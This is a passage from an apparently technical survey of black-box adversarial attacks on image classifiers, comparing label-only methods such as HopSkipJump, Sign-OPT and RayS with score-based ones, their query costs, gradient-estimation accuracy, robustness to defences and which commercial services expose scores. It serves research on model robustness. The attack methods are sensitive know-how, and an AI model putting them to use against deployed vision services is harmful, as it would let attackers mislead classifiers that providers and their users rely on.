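Stopping earlier may even be necessary. An L2 norm of 0.12 on a ResNet-50 input changes each value by about 0.0003 on average, a twelfth of an 8-bit level, so rounding would probably erase the change when the image is saved. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* reports this problem with a later label-only attack that alters a compressed representation of the image. The attack cut a ResNet-50's accuracy to 37.9% after 360 queries, but accuracy rose to 45.2% with more queries because they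 moved the images closer to the originals, and rounding then restored many of the correct labels.

### Estimating gradients from labels

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) replaces the random walk with an estimate of the gradient's direction. At a point x on the boundary, the attack draws random probes z and adds up φ(x + z) · z, where φ is +1 if the model mislabels its input and −1 if it labels it correctly. Reza and colleagues use almost the same sum, but weight each probe by the full difference in probability instead of its sign.

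A second approach searches over directions from the original image. Measuring the distance to the boundary in one direction takes a binary search, so comparing two directions by finite differences takes many queries. The Sign-OPT attack instead tilts the direction slightly, keeps the distance the same and makes one query. The boundary is farther away in the new direction if the label is still correct, and nearer if it is wrong. The attack multiplies each tilt by the sign of the change in distance and adds up the results.

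Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, worked out how accurate this is. With q perpendicular random directions and p input values, the estimate has an average cosine with the true gradient of g of about

√(2q / (πp)).

Exact slopes along the same directions would give a cosine of √(q/p), and using just their signs lowers it by only about 20%. The attacker can make up for this with 1.57 times as many directions. For 200 directions on a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine is 0.20 with signs and 0.26 with exact slopes.

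A label-only attack needs more queries mainly because it has to find the boundary, which is often far from the original image, return to it by binary search after each update, and keep reducing the distance. A score-based attack can start measuring at the original image and stop as soon as the label changes within the perturbation limit. Dashtbani and colleagues report that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands.

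Surrogate models help here too, if the attacker weights them properly. Suppose a surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the true gradient. By Ma and colleagues' formulas, using only the sign of the slope along the surrogate's gradient, as for the other directions, raises the estimate's cosine on CIFAR-10 from 0.20 to only 0.21. Measuring that slope by binary search raises the cosine to about 0.36.

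In 2026, *Bias in Zeroth-Order Normal Estimation for Decision-Based Attacks* examined errors in the normal estimates that label-only attacks use. With limited queries, small probes give reliable estimates for only a few important pixels, and random error dominates the rest. The cosine formula leads to the same conclusion. At a cosine of 0.20, a pixel's slope has to be about five times the typical size before it exceeds the noise in its estimate. Using scores instead of labels lowers this only to about four times, so score-based attacks have the problem too.

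The paper's remedy uses the perturbation made so far. Important pixels tend to have changed more, so the attack shrinks the changes to other pixels and puts more of the distortion on the important ones. This makes sense for L2 distortion, because the smallest change that reaches a flat boundary is proportional to the gradient.

For L-infinity attacks, the signs of the gradient are enough. RayS starts by shifting every input value in the same direction, then flips the sign of the shift in one block at a time and keeps each flip that reduces the distance to the decision boundary. It is close to a label-only version of SignHunter that uses this distance in place of the loss. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity* that attacks of this kind implicitly recover the signs of the gradient.

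The paper's first theorem is too weak to explain why the method works in practice. It guarantees that at least one of m random sign patterns will have a chosen cosine similarity with the gradient, but the required m grows exponentially with the number of input values. For a cosine similarity of 0.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, the guarantee requires more than 10⁵³ patterns.

RayS depends on neighbouring pixels having gradients of the same sign. When a block contains both signs, the effects of flipping it partly cancel. Liu and colleagues therefore start from a pattern based on the image's frequencies and keep its coherent regions together during the search. They report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, particularly with few queries.

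### Labels and simple defences

Brendel and colleagues argue that label-only attacks withstand simple defences better than score-based attacks do. This holds for defences that change only the scores, such as Random Logit Scaling, Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion. These preserve the label, so a label-only attacker receives the same answers as it would without the defence.

"Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks" tested the argument on defensively distilled networks, where the fast gradient sign method failed completely. The Boundary Attack still worked, although its median L2 distortion rose from 1.68 to 1.81 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10. The paper describes the distortions as fairly similar, but the CIFAR-10 distortion rose by about half.

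They also expect randomness inside the model to have little effect on labels, but did not test this. Noise flips labels most easily near the decision boundary, where label-only attacks make most of their queries. Zheng and colleagues ran targeted label-only attacks with up to 100,000 queries against input noise and adversarial training. Two random searches, SFA and RayS, succeeded on over 70% of images under every defence, while three attacks that estimate gradients reached around 40%. Sign-OPT and its predecessor, OPT, often failed on every image. Both compare distances to the boundary along slightly different directions, so noise can hide the difference, as it does with ZOO's short probes.

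Label-only attacks are therefore not robust as a class. Adversarial training also lowered their success rates, whereas input noise mainly increased the number of queries they needed.

### Which services return scores

Brendel and colleagues also argue that real applications rarely reveal scores. Some services, however, return partial ones. In 2023, Suya and colleagues noted that Clarifai's models returned scores for up to 200 classes per image, and that Google Cloud Vision chose from tens of thousands of labels, too many to return a score for each in every response.

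Liu and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that medical systems and commercial interfaces deliberately hide their scores. They cite Core ML, Apple's software for running models on its devices, but Core ML can return a probability for every class. These examples do not show how many services return scores in 2026. When a multimodal model answers in words, a label-only attack can use the answer as a label, but a score-based attack also needs the provider to return probabilities for the possible words.

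Providers can also monitor queries for suspicious sequences, such as many near-copies of one image. Score-based and label-only attacks both produce such sequences, so an attack that needs fewer queries tends to be harder to detect as well as cheaper.

Label-only attacks can outperform score-based ones when a service returns only the top score. Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks in which the attacker saw only the top class and its score, with a budget of 100,000 queries. Their adaptation of Square attack to this setting clearly beat the version of NES designed for it, but SignFlip, which ignores the score, did better than both over most of the query range. With every score available, the best attacks succeeded almost every time within 10,000 queries, compared with 20% for the best label-only attack.
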